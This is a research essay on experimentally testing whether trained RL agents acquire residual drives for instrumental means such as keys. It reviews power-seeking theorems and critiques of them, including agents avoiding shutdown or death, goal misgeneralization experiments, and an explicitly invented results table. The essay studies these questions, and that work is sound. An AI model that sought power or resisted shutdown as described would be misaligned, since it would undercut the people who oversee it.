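The agent might also have a habit of turning towards the corner where keys usually lie. Psychologists distinguish actions, which an animal performs with its goal in memory, from habits, which are more automatic. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, argue that to prove a habit, researchers must show that a stimulus controls the response, not only that the response persists after the reward has lost its value. They trained rats to make a different response to each of two signals, with the same outcome for both. Devaluing the outcome didn't reduce the rats' responding, which was specific to the signal. Researchers could run a similar test on the maze agent by putting the key in an unfamiliar place that takes different moves to reach. A habit tied to the scene would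 disappear or take the agent to the old corner, whereas a drive would take it to the key.

If people are a guide, long training alone doesn't make habit the more likely explanation. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in healthy people by training them far beyond what learning required.

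Another possibility is that the agent hasn't understood its goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums with exactly two unknown variables, where it had to ask the user for the values. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the right answer only after the user had told it. The model could evidently do the sum, but the exchange doesn't show whether it was drawn to asking questions or had failed to recognize that this task didn't require any. In the maze, the experimenter can test whether the agent responds to its goal by changing the goal but not the layout. If the agent goes to the blue tile when told blue and to the red tile when told red, it is using at least the color specified in its goal.

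False beliefs are harder to detect, because the agent may read its goal correctly and still act as if there were a door where there is none. To look for such errors in their language-model agent, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the agent's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. This check is rough because the probe identified only about 70% of the squares correctly, but it suggests that many apparent lapses in pursuing a goal are due to false beliefs about the world.

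An agent unsure whether it will meet a locked door may also fetch a key as insurance. The experimenter can remove most of this uncertainty by showing the agent the whole maze and ending the episode as soon as it reaches its goal. An even better check is to make the detour for the key longer than b, the number of steps a key saves at a locked door. Even an agent certain of meeting a locked door would then do better without the key, so neither hedging nor a false belief about doors would justify the trip. This check works only if the agent can walk around a locked door by taking b extra steps. If a locked door made the goal unreachable, even a small chance of one could justify a long detour.

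Finally, an agent that has only learned to go to the key and then to the goal might get lost without a key, so the experimenter should also test it in the same maze with the key removed.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turn this kind of comparison into a formula. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which an agent uses the capabilities it has towards a given goal:

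GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

R_actual is the agent's average score, R_random is the score from acting at random, and R_capable is the best score an agent with the same capabilities could get. A weak agent that does its best therefore scores 1. To estimate R_capable, Everitt and colleagues test each part of a task separately. One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. They first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, then simulate how tall a tower it could build with errors of that size. They tested eight models in early 2025, and all eight took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was part of a larger task. Most fell short of full goal-directedness.

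The maze agent's score in the maze without a key can stand in for R_capable. If the score drops when a useless key appears, the agent could have done better but didn't use that ability. But a low GD doesn't show what the agent is pursuing instead, if anything. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measure directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, and that a model trained to keep its answers short might score badly for that reason.

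### How far behaviour can identify a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In any single environment, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and Amin and Singh separate two reasons for this. The harmless one is that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change what the agent does in any environment. Observers can therefore learn only how much an agent values one thing relative to another, which is why it makes sense to express a drive as how much of something else the agent will give up for it.

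The other reason is that the environment may never force the agent to choose. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and new environments can remove it. In their example with squares x and y, moving the walls shows first that the agent values y at all, and then roughly how much. The agent goes to y instead of x when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

They also prove that an experimenter with complete control over how actions lead from one state to another can find the reward of each of d states to within ε, using a number of experiments that grows only with log(d/ε). The experimenter first finds the best state by having the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the candidates each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the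 worst. The odds at which it switches give the value of that state.

In practice, experimenters can usually do little more than move walls. Amin and Singh simulated this with mazes on 10 × 10 grids where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When they used a single maze to estimate the rewards, even their best attempt was off by more than 5 on the worst-estimated square. They identified the rewards effectively by choosing a series of mazes, each meant to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

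These results assume an agent that behaves optimally and has one fixed reward function. A trained network makes mistakes, and a goal-conditioned agent changes its goal from one episode to the next. The method can still be adapted. If r_g is the reward for goal g, the experimenter can ask whether the agent behaves as if its reward were

r_g + w · (picked up a key)

with the same w for every goal. If each step costs 1, such an agent would accept any detour shorter than w, so w is roughly its price of gathering. Shared competence corresponds to w = 0.

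Even an agent that always makes the best choice given its beliefs can be unpredictable if those beliefs are wrong about something that training never tested. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work on its patients, and then meets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything the AI has observed. In one, treatment A now succeeds in 80% of cases and B in 20%, while in the other, A succeeds in 40% and B in 80%. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it would now choose.

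Bellot and colleagues prove that if observers know that something has changed but not how, an agent's past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. Observing an agent that has mastered several environments narrows the possibilities. They also consider an agent that has come to pursue something other than the reward observers can see, as an agent with a residual drive would. Observers can't infer anything about this agent's choices in a new environment unless they assume something about how what it pursues is related to the visible reward.

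Because of these limits, a new test should combine a held-out goal with a maze made of familiar parts. If the doors are unfamiliar, the agent may take a useless detour because it has false beliefs about what keys do there, so the detour is weaker evidence of a drive.

### Does "drive" say more than "generalises badly"?

A sceptic could accept all these measurements and still object to the word "drive". They could argue that an agent that fetches useless keys simply has a policy that generalises badly, and that the word adds only a suggestion of desire.

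One reply relies only on behaviour. A policy that generalises badly might get stuck against a wall, move at random or run past its target. An agent with a drive should find its way to the key by new routes and under new goals, and give up a similar amount each time to reach it. Shah and colleagues define goals in general by behaviour, without requiring a model to have a desire or any internal representation of its goal.

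Langosco and colleagues measure this difference by comparing how probable a path is if the agent is seeking some reward with how probable it is if the agent is following a fixed, unoptimised policy. In a small grid, one policy kept navigating to where the goal used to be, and the method gave a probability above 0.99 that it was seeking a reward. For a policy that had memorised a path and got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was about 0.07. An experimenter could test a drive for keys in a similar way, by estimating w in half the mazes and checking whether it predicts the pickups in the other half. But the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and its result depends on which goals the experimenter considers in advance.

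Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score measures an objective property of the agent. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. The maze agent might likewise be after keys, yellow things or the event of picking something up. Further tests can rule out some of these descriptions but never all, because there is always a finer distinction to draw. This is a serious problem for stating exactly what an agent's goal is. It matters less when testing for a residual drive, because the agent can give up more to get useless keys than to get neutral objects whichever description is most accurate. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful tools.

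The representational reply is that a drive has to be something inside the agent that causes the behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats a goal as a mental state that steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it. It also points out that acting on two combined goals is different from combining the behaviours that each goal would produce. This suggests a test, because an agent that had both the tile and the key as goals would plan an efficient route that takes in both, while an agent with a leftover tendency to approach keys might set off for the tile, swerve towards the key and double back.

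Researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone which mechanism produced it. Animals that stop working for a devalued reward might be planning with a model of the world or using stored predictions of which states usually follow which. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), either would explain the early devaluation results. Looking inside the agent has problems too, since different networks can produce the same behaviour in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only their weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. That is weak evidence against looking inside agents in general, because researchers usually study a network's activity as it responds to a situation, not its raw weights. But finding information in that activity doesn't show that the agent uses it. When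 Arghal and colleagues altered the activity at a single layer, the agent's choices didn't change.

The two replies support claims of different strength. An agent has a residual drive, as defined here, if it gathers more than it needs across new goals and routes and gives up a steady amount to do so. To claim that one internal component causes this excess gathering under every goal, researchers would have to intervene, for example by changing a part of the agent's value estimates that doesn't depend on the goal. A simpler intervention is to train the agent not to fetch useless keys under a few goals and then test it under others. If it also stops fetching them under the other goals, a shared cause becomes more likely. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may have had a separate habit for each goal or may have learned a few narrow exceptions to a general drive.

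## Choosing the environment, the goals and the means to watch

A means is convergent only relative to a set of goals. A key helps with most goals if most of them lie behind locked doors, and with none if every door is open. Experimenters choose the goals and the mazes, so they can work out how useful the key is before training any agents, and change the goals if that doesn't suit the test.

### Calculating how useful a state is

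Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined a measure for this, which they call POWER. It is roughly the best an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

D is the distribution of goals, each written as a reward function R over states. V*_R(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward that an agent with goal R can get starting from state s. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front rescales the result so that a reward of 1 on every future step gives a value of 1.

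In their example, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can stay put or move to a second state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If the agent has to come back after each visit to the second state, the POWER is in between, at about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

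A small version of the maze shows how the calculation works for a key. An agent stands empty-handed in a hall with a key and a vase. Room A is open, while rooms B and C are locked. Picking up an object or entering a room takes one step. The agent can enter any room if it holds the key, but if it holds the vase it can either enter room A or swap the vase for the key. Once in a room, it stays there forever. This gives six states. There are three goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step in one of the rooms and 0 elsewhere.

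Let γ be 0.9. An agent that holds the key is one step from any room, so its best total is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which rescales to 1. An agent without the key whose goal is B needs an extra step to fetch it, so its best total is 8.1, which rescales to 0.9. An agent already in room A gets the full amount if its goal is A and nothing otherwise.

| State | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | POWER, goals equally likely | POWER, goal A 90% of the time |
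|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, empty-handed | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.933 | 0.99 |
| Hall, with the vase | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.933 | 0.99 |
| Hall, with the key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Room A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.9 |
| Room B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.05 |
| Room C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.05 |

The vase adds nothing to the agent's POWER, so it is a suitable neutral object to compare with the key. The key adds a little POWER under both sets of goals, but under the second set, fetching it wastes a step in nine out of ten episodes.

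POWER misses this because it measures how good it is to have the key, but not what the agent gives up to get it. Gallow makes a similar point about wealth in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most goals. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a large gain under a few goals can outweigh a small loss under many.

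The experimenter should therefore also calculate how much the agent gains by fetching the key under each goal. In the example, fetching it lowers the best total for goal A from 9 to 8.1 and raises the best total for B or C from 0 to 8.1. If the three goals are equally likely, always fetching the key gives an average total 5.1 higher than never fetching it. If 90% of episodes have goal A, both policies average 8.1. The key is a convergent means in the first case, where fetching it raises the best total in two thirds of episodes, but not in the second, even though it has the highest POWER in both.

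### POWER in larger gridworlds

In a bigger grid with random goals, a program can estimate POWER by sampling. It gives each square a random reward between 0 and 1 and finds the best policy by value iteration, which keeps updating each square's value from those of its neighbours until the values settle. It repeats this with new rewards and averages the results.

In an open 3 × 3 grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner, because every square is within two steps of the centre, while opposite corners are four steps apart. In a maze, the pattern depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With γ at 0.01, almost nothing counts beyond the next step, so POWER is about equally high at every junction, lower in corridors and lowest in dead ends. With γ at 0.99, POWER is concentrated in a few squares near the middle of the maze, from which the agent can reach everything fairly quickly. A junction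 at the edge has less, even if it has just as many exits.

An experimenter watching for a tendency to keep options open should therefore calculate POWER with the discount rate used in training. Otherwise they may watch squares that were never especially useful to the agent. They should also use the training goals in place of random rewards. If all the training goals lie in the east wing, the middle of the maze may be no better than any other square on the way there.

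### Do the theorems predict what trained agents will do?

Turner and colleagues are best known for proving that optimal policies tend to seek POWER. "Tend to" refers to a count of the ways to reassign a reward function's rewards to different states. If the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, with the states relabelled, then for any reward function, at least as many reassignments give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. Under some further conditions, moving to the first state is also optimal at least as often as moving to the second.

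One of their applications is Pac-Man with its usual rules but without its usual scoring. Dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will therefore avoid an immediate death.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can learn little about any particular agent from facts about reassigned rewards. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. Most ways of shuffling those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent maximises the values it has. To draw a prediction from the theorem, one would have to argue that training could easily have given the agent the shuffled values instead. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across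 the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways of shuffling his values that would make him choose a crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

He also questions whether counting states is a good guide to behaviour. In his example, the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. If agents would in fact go there, designers could easily make them harmless. But if agents would recognise that one way of counting sheep is much like another, the number of states is not much help in predicting what they will do.

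A maze designer can make a similar mistake. A storeroom with fifty empty tiles contains fifty states, so it will look like a valuable place to be if each tile gets a random reward. But if no training goal involves those tiles, they add nothing to POWER calculated from the actual goals.

Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default*. He models an agent that chooses between sets of options, where each option is a lottery over final outcomes. If one set contains everything in the other and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the larger set. But he proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict, for every pair, which one such an agent is more likely to choose.

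His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, for example, the agent can either rule out one outcome and get one of the other three with equal probability, or raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leave 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should rule that outcome out, because it is then certain to be satisfied, compared with a 5/6 chance under the other option. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should raise the chance of that outcome, because its chance of being satisfied is then 1/2 instead of 1/3. Ranking the two options by how much power they give therefore can't predict both choices.

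The key in the hall raises a similar problem. If picking it up took no time, an agent with the key could do everything an agent without it could do, and more. But picking it up takes a step, so the agent gives up the chance to be in room A one step sooner. The two sets of options therefore overlap, but neither contains the other, and which is better depends on the goal. Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would be tempted by such power whatever their goals, unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or could already expect to do very well without it.

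Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. In a one-off choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more acts or several stages, it is somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that allow for more choices later. But when there are many acts, even the one it is most likely to choose can be very unlikely.

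A bias towards more choices is also different from a bias towards survival or resources. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, some agents with random desires are much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing may lead to further choices.

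These objections are much more serious for forecasts about future AI than for an experiment. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls one of them designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build an agent, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people make. In an experiment, those choices are known, so the experimenter can calculate the value of the key under each chosen goal instead of assuming random goals or counting reassignments. Tarsney's problem of unrankable options disappears for the same reason.

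But even an exact calculation of this kind only describes what an optimal agent would do. Turner and Tadepalli point out in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and they extend the theory to other kinds of decision-making. The difference matters here because an optimal agent never makes a useless detour, so it has no residual drive however convergent the key is. An experimenter can therefore use the calculation to identify the means an agent has had reason to use during training, but not to determine whether the agent has come to pursue them for their own sake.

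Gallow also distinguishes models in which an agent can care only about the final result from models in which it can care about how it gets there too. The calculation leaves out preferences about how the agent gets there. The three goals in the hall reward only being in a room, but a network trained on them could still come to favour routes that include picking up a key, even though the reward function doesn't include that preference.

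### Three kinds of diversity

Researchers often describe training as diverse without saying what varies. For this question, at least three things can vary separately: the goals, the layouts and how useful the means is. Each of the following training sets varies one of these a lot and the others little.

| Training set | Goals | Layouts | Usefulness of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch any of 1,000 objects, all in the same locked room | Many | One | Always the same |
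| Reach the blue tile in a million mazes, each with a two-step detour to a key that saves five steps | One | Many | Always the same |
| Reach one of three tiles in twenty mazes, with open, locked and avoidable doors and keys at various distances | Few | Few | Ranges from harmful to essential |

The first two sets contain many tasks, but none in which the agent should leave the key alone. An agent that always fetches it could therefore get a perfect score on either set. The third set is much smaller, but it is the only one that penalises an agent for fetching every key.

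The useful share, the fraction of tasks in which the key is worth fetching, captures only part of the third kind of diversity. Suppose the useful share is 80%. If the other 20% of tasks all take place in open rooms, the agent can get a perfect score by fetching the key whenever it sees a locked door. Now suppose that half of that 20% have a locked door, but the key is ten steps away and walking around the door takes only four. The useful share is still 80%, but that rule now fails, because the agent has to compare the steps needed to fetch the key with the steps the key saves.

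The experimenter can check whether the key's usefulness varies by having a planning program calculate the gain from fetching it in each training task, then plotting the results as a histogram. A single tall bar means the key is about equally useful in every task, however many goals and mazes there are. A good training set for this experiment would include some tasks in which fetching the key helps a lot, some in which it wastes time, and some in which it makes almost no difference.

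Adding goals usually changes the other kinds of diversity too. If an experimenter adds 200 goals set in open rooms to a training set full of locked doors, the agent gets both more goals and a lower useful share. If it then stops fetching useless keys, either change could be the reason. To separate their effects, the experimenter can train agents on all eight combinations of few or many goals, few or many layouts, and one or many degrees of usefulness. The number of training episodes and the useful share should be the same in all eight. In the sets with one degree of usefulness, the key should bring the same gain whenever it is useful and the same loss whenever it isn't.

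### Comparing the candidate environments

A suitable environment needs a means that earns no reward of its own, because otherwise gathering it is part of the goal. The means should also be clearly useless under some goals, and the experimenter should be able to change the goal without changing the layout. The experimenter also needs to be able to calculate the best policy, or at least a very good one. Training each agent should take little compute, because each condition needs many agents.

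| Environment | Means to watch | Goals | Best policy | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | Keys, boxes, open routes | Any that the experimenter writes | Exact, by search | Low |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Keys, objects that combine into new ones | Millions of ready-made tasks, plus custom ones | By search when there are few objects | Low on a graphics processor |
| Procgen | Keys in one of its games | One per game unless modified | By search in the maze games | Moderate |
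| Crafter and Craftax | Wood, stone, tools, food | A fixed list of achievements unless modified | Usually only approximate | High for Crafter, much lower for Craftax |
| XLand | Movable objects, ramps, information about other players | Logical formulas about objects and players | Usually unknown | Very high |

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid mazes with keys, doors, balls and boxes. The agent receives its goal as a short text. Even with a locked door and several objects, a small maze has few enough possible states for a computer to find the shortest solution almost at once. By default the agent sees only the squares in front of it, so researchers testing for residual drives should switch on the option to show the whole grid. Turning takes a step, so the length of a detour to fetch a key depends on which way the agent is facing. The agent can also carry only one object at a time. If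 its goal is to carry a ball, picking up a useless key adds the steps needed to fetch the key and another to put it down.

XLand-MiniGrid combines MiniGrid's simple grids with rules and goals like those in DeepMind's XLand. A rule might turn a ball and a box into a key when they are next to each other. It runs on graphics processors at millions of steps per second, which makes it practical to train hundreds of agents. Its ready-made tasks can include objects irrelevant to the goal, which could serve as neutral objects. However, researchers mostly use it to study agents that must discover the rules by trial and error. When the rules are hidden, picking up a useless object may be a sensible way to find out what it does. To test for a residual drive, researchers would have to tell the agent the rules or wait until it has clearly learned them.

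Procgen is a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Langosco and colleagues modified some of these games for their coin and key experiments. Each game has endless layouts but only one fixed goal, so Procgen lacks the first kind of diversity. An experimenter could add a goal input, but that would require rewriting much of the game. The agent also sees the screen as an image, which makes it harder to tell a drive from an attraction to a colour.

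Crafter is a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. Its resources are more realistic than a single key, because wood and stone have several uses and the agent can store them. But Crafter rewards the agent the first time in each episode that it collects wood, places a stone or makes a pickaxe, so an agent that gathers wood it doesn't need may just be repeating what it was rewarded for. An experimenter would have to replace these rewards with goals that don't reward gathering itself.

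Craftax, released in 2024, includes a much faster version of Crafter, on which a single graphics processor can run a billion training steps in under an hour. It also includes a larger game with more materials and enemies. CrafText, from 2025, adds written instructions to Craftax, which makes it easier to vary the goal. Neither offers an exact solution for most goals, so an experimenter couldn't always tell whether a piece of wood was useless. A practical compromise is to train agents in the full game and test them only in small scenes where a planner can work out whether the wood is useful.

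Newer systems offer even more variety. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a world that a person or an agent can explore in real time. But a neural network generates each world as the agent moves, so there is no explicit map for a planning program to search, which makes it hard to establish whether a means is useless.

MiniGrid mazes running on a fast implementation seem the best choice for a first experiment. An experimenter can calculate the value of every key under every goal, although the mazes are far simpler than any world in which a convergent drive would matter. Craftax would be a sensible second step, to test whether a result holds when the agent has many resources to gather and store.

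### What researchers saw in XLand

XLand is the environment where researchers have reported the most general behaviour. In the 2021 study by Stooke and colleagues, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, covering about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The agents then did well at games they had never trained on, including hide and seek and capture the flag. They used trial and error, made simple use of tools and sometimes cooperated. When a goal could be met in several ways, they could switch between them partway through.

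These habits appeared under goals the agents had never met, but that isn't evidence of general drives if they are useful under all of those goals, because shared competence would also make them general. Nearly every XLand goal is about where objects and players are in relation to each other. Moving objects around changes those relations, so experimenting is a reasonable thing to try whenever the agent doesn't know how to satisfy its goal.

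How the experimenting ended is more informative. An XLand agent earns reward for every step on which its goal is satisfied, so it loses reward if it disturbs an arrangement that works. The agent that Stooke and colleagues describe stopped moving objects once it had satisfied its goal. This counts slightly against an unconditional drive to experiment, although a drive that switches off when the agent is succeeding would also make it stop.

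In 2023, DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in a second version of XLand, which added rules for turning objects into other objects. The agent didn't know all of the rules in advance and had several attempts at each task. It explored in a way that seemed to test hypotheses, then used what it found. Exploring was again the right thing to do, because the agent needed to learn the rules.

To look for a drive to experiment, researchers would have to put an XLand agent in a situation where experimenting is pointless. For example, the agent might need to stand next to a yellow sphere in plain view a few steps away, with a pile of unrelated objects to one side. Every step spent on the pile would delay the reward. The researchers would compare how often the agent goes to the pile with how often it goes to an equally distant group of objects that it can't move. XLand's size makes this harder, since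 usually no planning program can confirm that the pile is useless, and training enough agents to compare random seeds would be very expensive.

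## Testing resource gathering with goals that make it useless or costly

After a planning program calculates a key's value under each goal, the experimenter can freeze a trained agent's weights and put the agent in mazes where the key is worth nothing. An agent can fetch a useless key for several reasons, so one such maze shows little about why it did. Five tests on the same agent distinguish most of these reasons. All five should use goals held out of training, because the agent may have learned exceptions for the goals it practised.

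The table gives results for an imaginary agent, and all its numbers are invented. The vase is the neutral object.

| Test | Agent takes the key | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Useless key on one of the shortest routes | 40% | 10% for a vase in the same place |
| Useless key that adds six steps | 20% | 2% for a vase in the same place |
| Useless key that adds two steps, when the agent already holds a key | 9% | 35% when the agent holds nothing |
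| Goal changes while the agent is walking to the key, which now adds two steps | 55% | 35% when the episode starts on that square with the new goal |
| Key needed to open a locked door | 98% | 40% in the same maze when the goal is in the open |

### A useless key, first free and then at a price

The agent starts in an open room and has to reach a blue tile two columns to the right and three rows up. Ten different routes get there in five steps. Only one of them passes through the bottom right corner, where the key is. An agent that picked among the ten routes at random would step on the key 10% of the time, which is how often the imaginary agent steps on the vase. It takes the key 40% of the time, so its excess gathering is 30 points. (Real agents often favour one route, such as going right first, so the experimenter should also run mirror images of each room.)

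How much of the 30-point difference could be due to chance depends on the number of rooms. The standard error of the difference for a single agent is about 1.8 points with 1,000 rooms for each object and 5.7 points with 100. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of 100 agents, trained from different random seeds, on the same 1,000 held-out levels, which is a good standard.

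Comparing keys with vases controls for wandering and salience, but if the agent gives up nothing by taking keys, a preference for them is only weak evidence of a drive. The test is more informative when the agent takes keys no more often than vases, because such an agent is unlikely to give something up to get a key.

The next test is to move the key further from the route, so that fetching it reduces the agent's reward. Suppose the imaginary agent takes the key 35% of the time when it adds two steps, 27% when it adds four and 20% when it adds six. A six-step detour then halves the pickup rate from its level when the key adds no steps. At six steps, pickup of the vase has dropped to 2%, so the agent still takes the key 18 percentage points more often than the vase. If a key saves at most five steps at a locked door, a six-step detour is never worthwhile, so insurance against locked doors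 and false beliefs about doors are poor explanations for the 18-point difference.

An agent with frozen weights cannot learn from a penalty for touching the key, so the penalty would lower its score without affecting its choices. To make gathering count against the agent, the experimenter would have to put the penalty into the goal, for example "reach the blue tile without touching the key". But if every training goal that mentioned a key required fetching one, the agent might go to the key just because the goal mentions it. Running the same maze with the goal "reach the blue tile without touching the vase" would show whether the agent understands prohibitions at all.

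Detours can mislead too, because a high price in steps may be a low price in reward if training barely penalised extra steps.

### When the agent already has enough

An agent might fetch a key in case it has overlooked a door. One key is enough for that, so the experimenter can give the agent a key at the start and see whether it goes out of its way for another. This test requires an environment where the agent can carry several objects, which standard MiniGrid doesn't allow.

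The imaginary agent takes the spare key 9% of the time when it already holds one, compared with 35% when it holds nothing. The drop suggests that the agent is drawn to having a key more than to picking keys up. It could still have a drive to hold a key, which one key would satisfy, as a meal satisfies hunger. Taking a key as insurance would produce the same drop, but that explanation fits badly with the six-step detours.

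This test is easy to spoil. If the agent rarely held a spare key in training, an odd result may only reflect an unfamiliar situation. The agent also has to be able to see what it is carrying, and a plain number is a safer display than pictures of keys, which could distract it.

### When the goal changes partway

Suppose the agent is fetching the key because its goal is a red tile behind a locked door. When it has almost reached the key, the experimenter changes the goal to the blue tile, which is in the open, so fetching the key now adds two steps. This imaginary agent still takes the key 55% of the time, compared with only 35% when an episode begins on the same square with the blue tile as the goal.

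The 20-point difference comes from what happened before the change. The agent may have kept following its earlier plan or been slow to register the new goal. Neither is a drive for keys, so only the 35% is evidence about whether the agent has one. A network without memory cannot produce this difference, because it receives the same input in both cases.

In most goal-conditioned training the goal stays fixed for the whole episode, so the agent may never have learned that it can change. To check whether the agent follows a new goal, the experimenter can run a control without keys in which the goal switches from one open tile to another. If the agent doesn't follow the new goal, the experimenter could add such switches to training. But if goals can change at any moment, it makes sense for the agent to pick up a key that is useless now, because it may be useful soon. Allowing at most one switch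 per episode, and making sure the agent has learned this limit, removes the reason to take the key once the switch has happened.

### When the agent needs the key

The experimenter also has to show that the agent can use keys when its goal requires them. The cleanest test keeps the maze the same, with a blue tile in the open and a red one behind a locked door, and changes only which tile is the goal. The imaginary agent takes the key 98% of the time when the goal is the red tile and 40% of the time when it is the blue one. It evidently uses its goal to decide whether to take the key, although not perfectly.

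Without this check, an agent that never touched a useless key might seem to have no drive to collect keys when it had never learned what they are for. Passing is not evidence against a drive, because an agent that fetched every key it saw would also do perfectly on the red tile. It makes sense to run this test first, since the other results in the table mean little for an agent that fails it.

The imaginary agent therefore has a moderate residual drive to hold keys. It will take about six extra steps to get a key it doesn't need, but once it has one, it has little drive to get more. It still uses keys competently.

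### Keys and Chests

Two published experiments cover parts of this battery. Keys and Chests is the closest to the test with a spare key. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) adapted it from a Procgen maze game in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of Langosco and colleagues' paper. The agent picks up a key by walking over it and opens a chest by walking into it, which uses up one key. Only opening chests earns reward.

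The agent saw the maze as an image and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, which had twice as many chests as keys. The test kept the task the same except that it had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were surplus.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Koch and colleagues describe its apparent objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it may have learned this because it picks up keys more often than it opens chests, and the two were correlated in training.

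This describes the agent's behaviour but gives no pickup rates and includes no neutral object for comparison. The only measurement reported is average reward, which was much lower in the test than in training. That drop is hard to interpret on its own because the number of chests the agent can open is limited by the number of keys in training and by the number of chests in the test. Unless the two limits are equal, even a perfect agent would score differently. A fairer measure would be the agent's reward as a share of the maximum possible in each level, along with the number of steps it spent on surplus keys.

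Collecting surplus keys reduced the agents' reward only slightly. The agents discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so spending 40 steps on extra keys before opening the last chest reduces the value of that chest's reward by about 4%. Because the loss is so small, even training that included some surplus keys might correct the habit slowly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which reuses the environment, found that the problem persisted under ordinary training until about 10% of levels had surplus keys.

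A reader commenting on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a 2021 blog post by jbkjr and Langosco, wondered whether the agent had instead learned to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. An agent following that routine would make the same detours without valuing keys beyond their use. Since keys were scarce in training, collecting them all first would rarely have hurt the agent's performance much.

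Varying the distance to a surplus key could help to separate the two readings. Suppose the agent has a key in hand and the last chest is beside it. If the agent follows a fixed routine, it should fetch the surplus key however far away it is. If it places a limited value on keys, it should open the chest first once the surplus key is far enough away. It would also help to let the episode continue after the last chest is open. The routine is then over, so it couldn't explain why an agent still goes after new keys.

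The deeper problem is that the agent had no reason to learn when a key is surplus. To know that, it has to compare the keys it holds with the chests that remain. Both are visible on the screen, but training had twice as many chests as keys, so the comparison always gave the same result. The useful share was therefore about 1, and training put no pressure on the agent to distinguish useful keys from surplus ones. A residual drive requires that the agent can tell the keys are useless, and it is doubtful that this agent could, since it may never have learned to make the comparison.

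### Monster Gridworld

In Monster Gridworld, shields stop being useful partway through the episode, somewhat as a means does when the goal changes. Shah and colleagues placed an agent on a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. If it is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can carry up to ten shields, which never earn points themselves. It sees the whole grid and the number of shields it holds.

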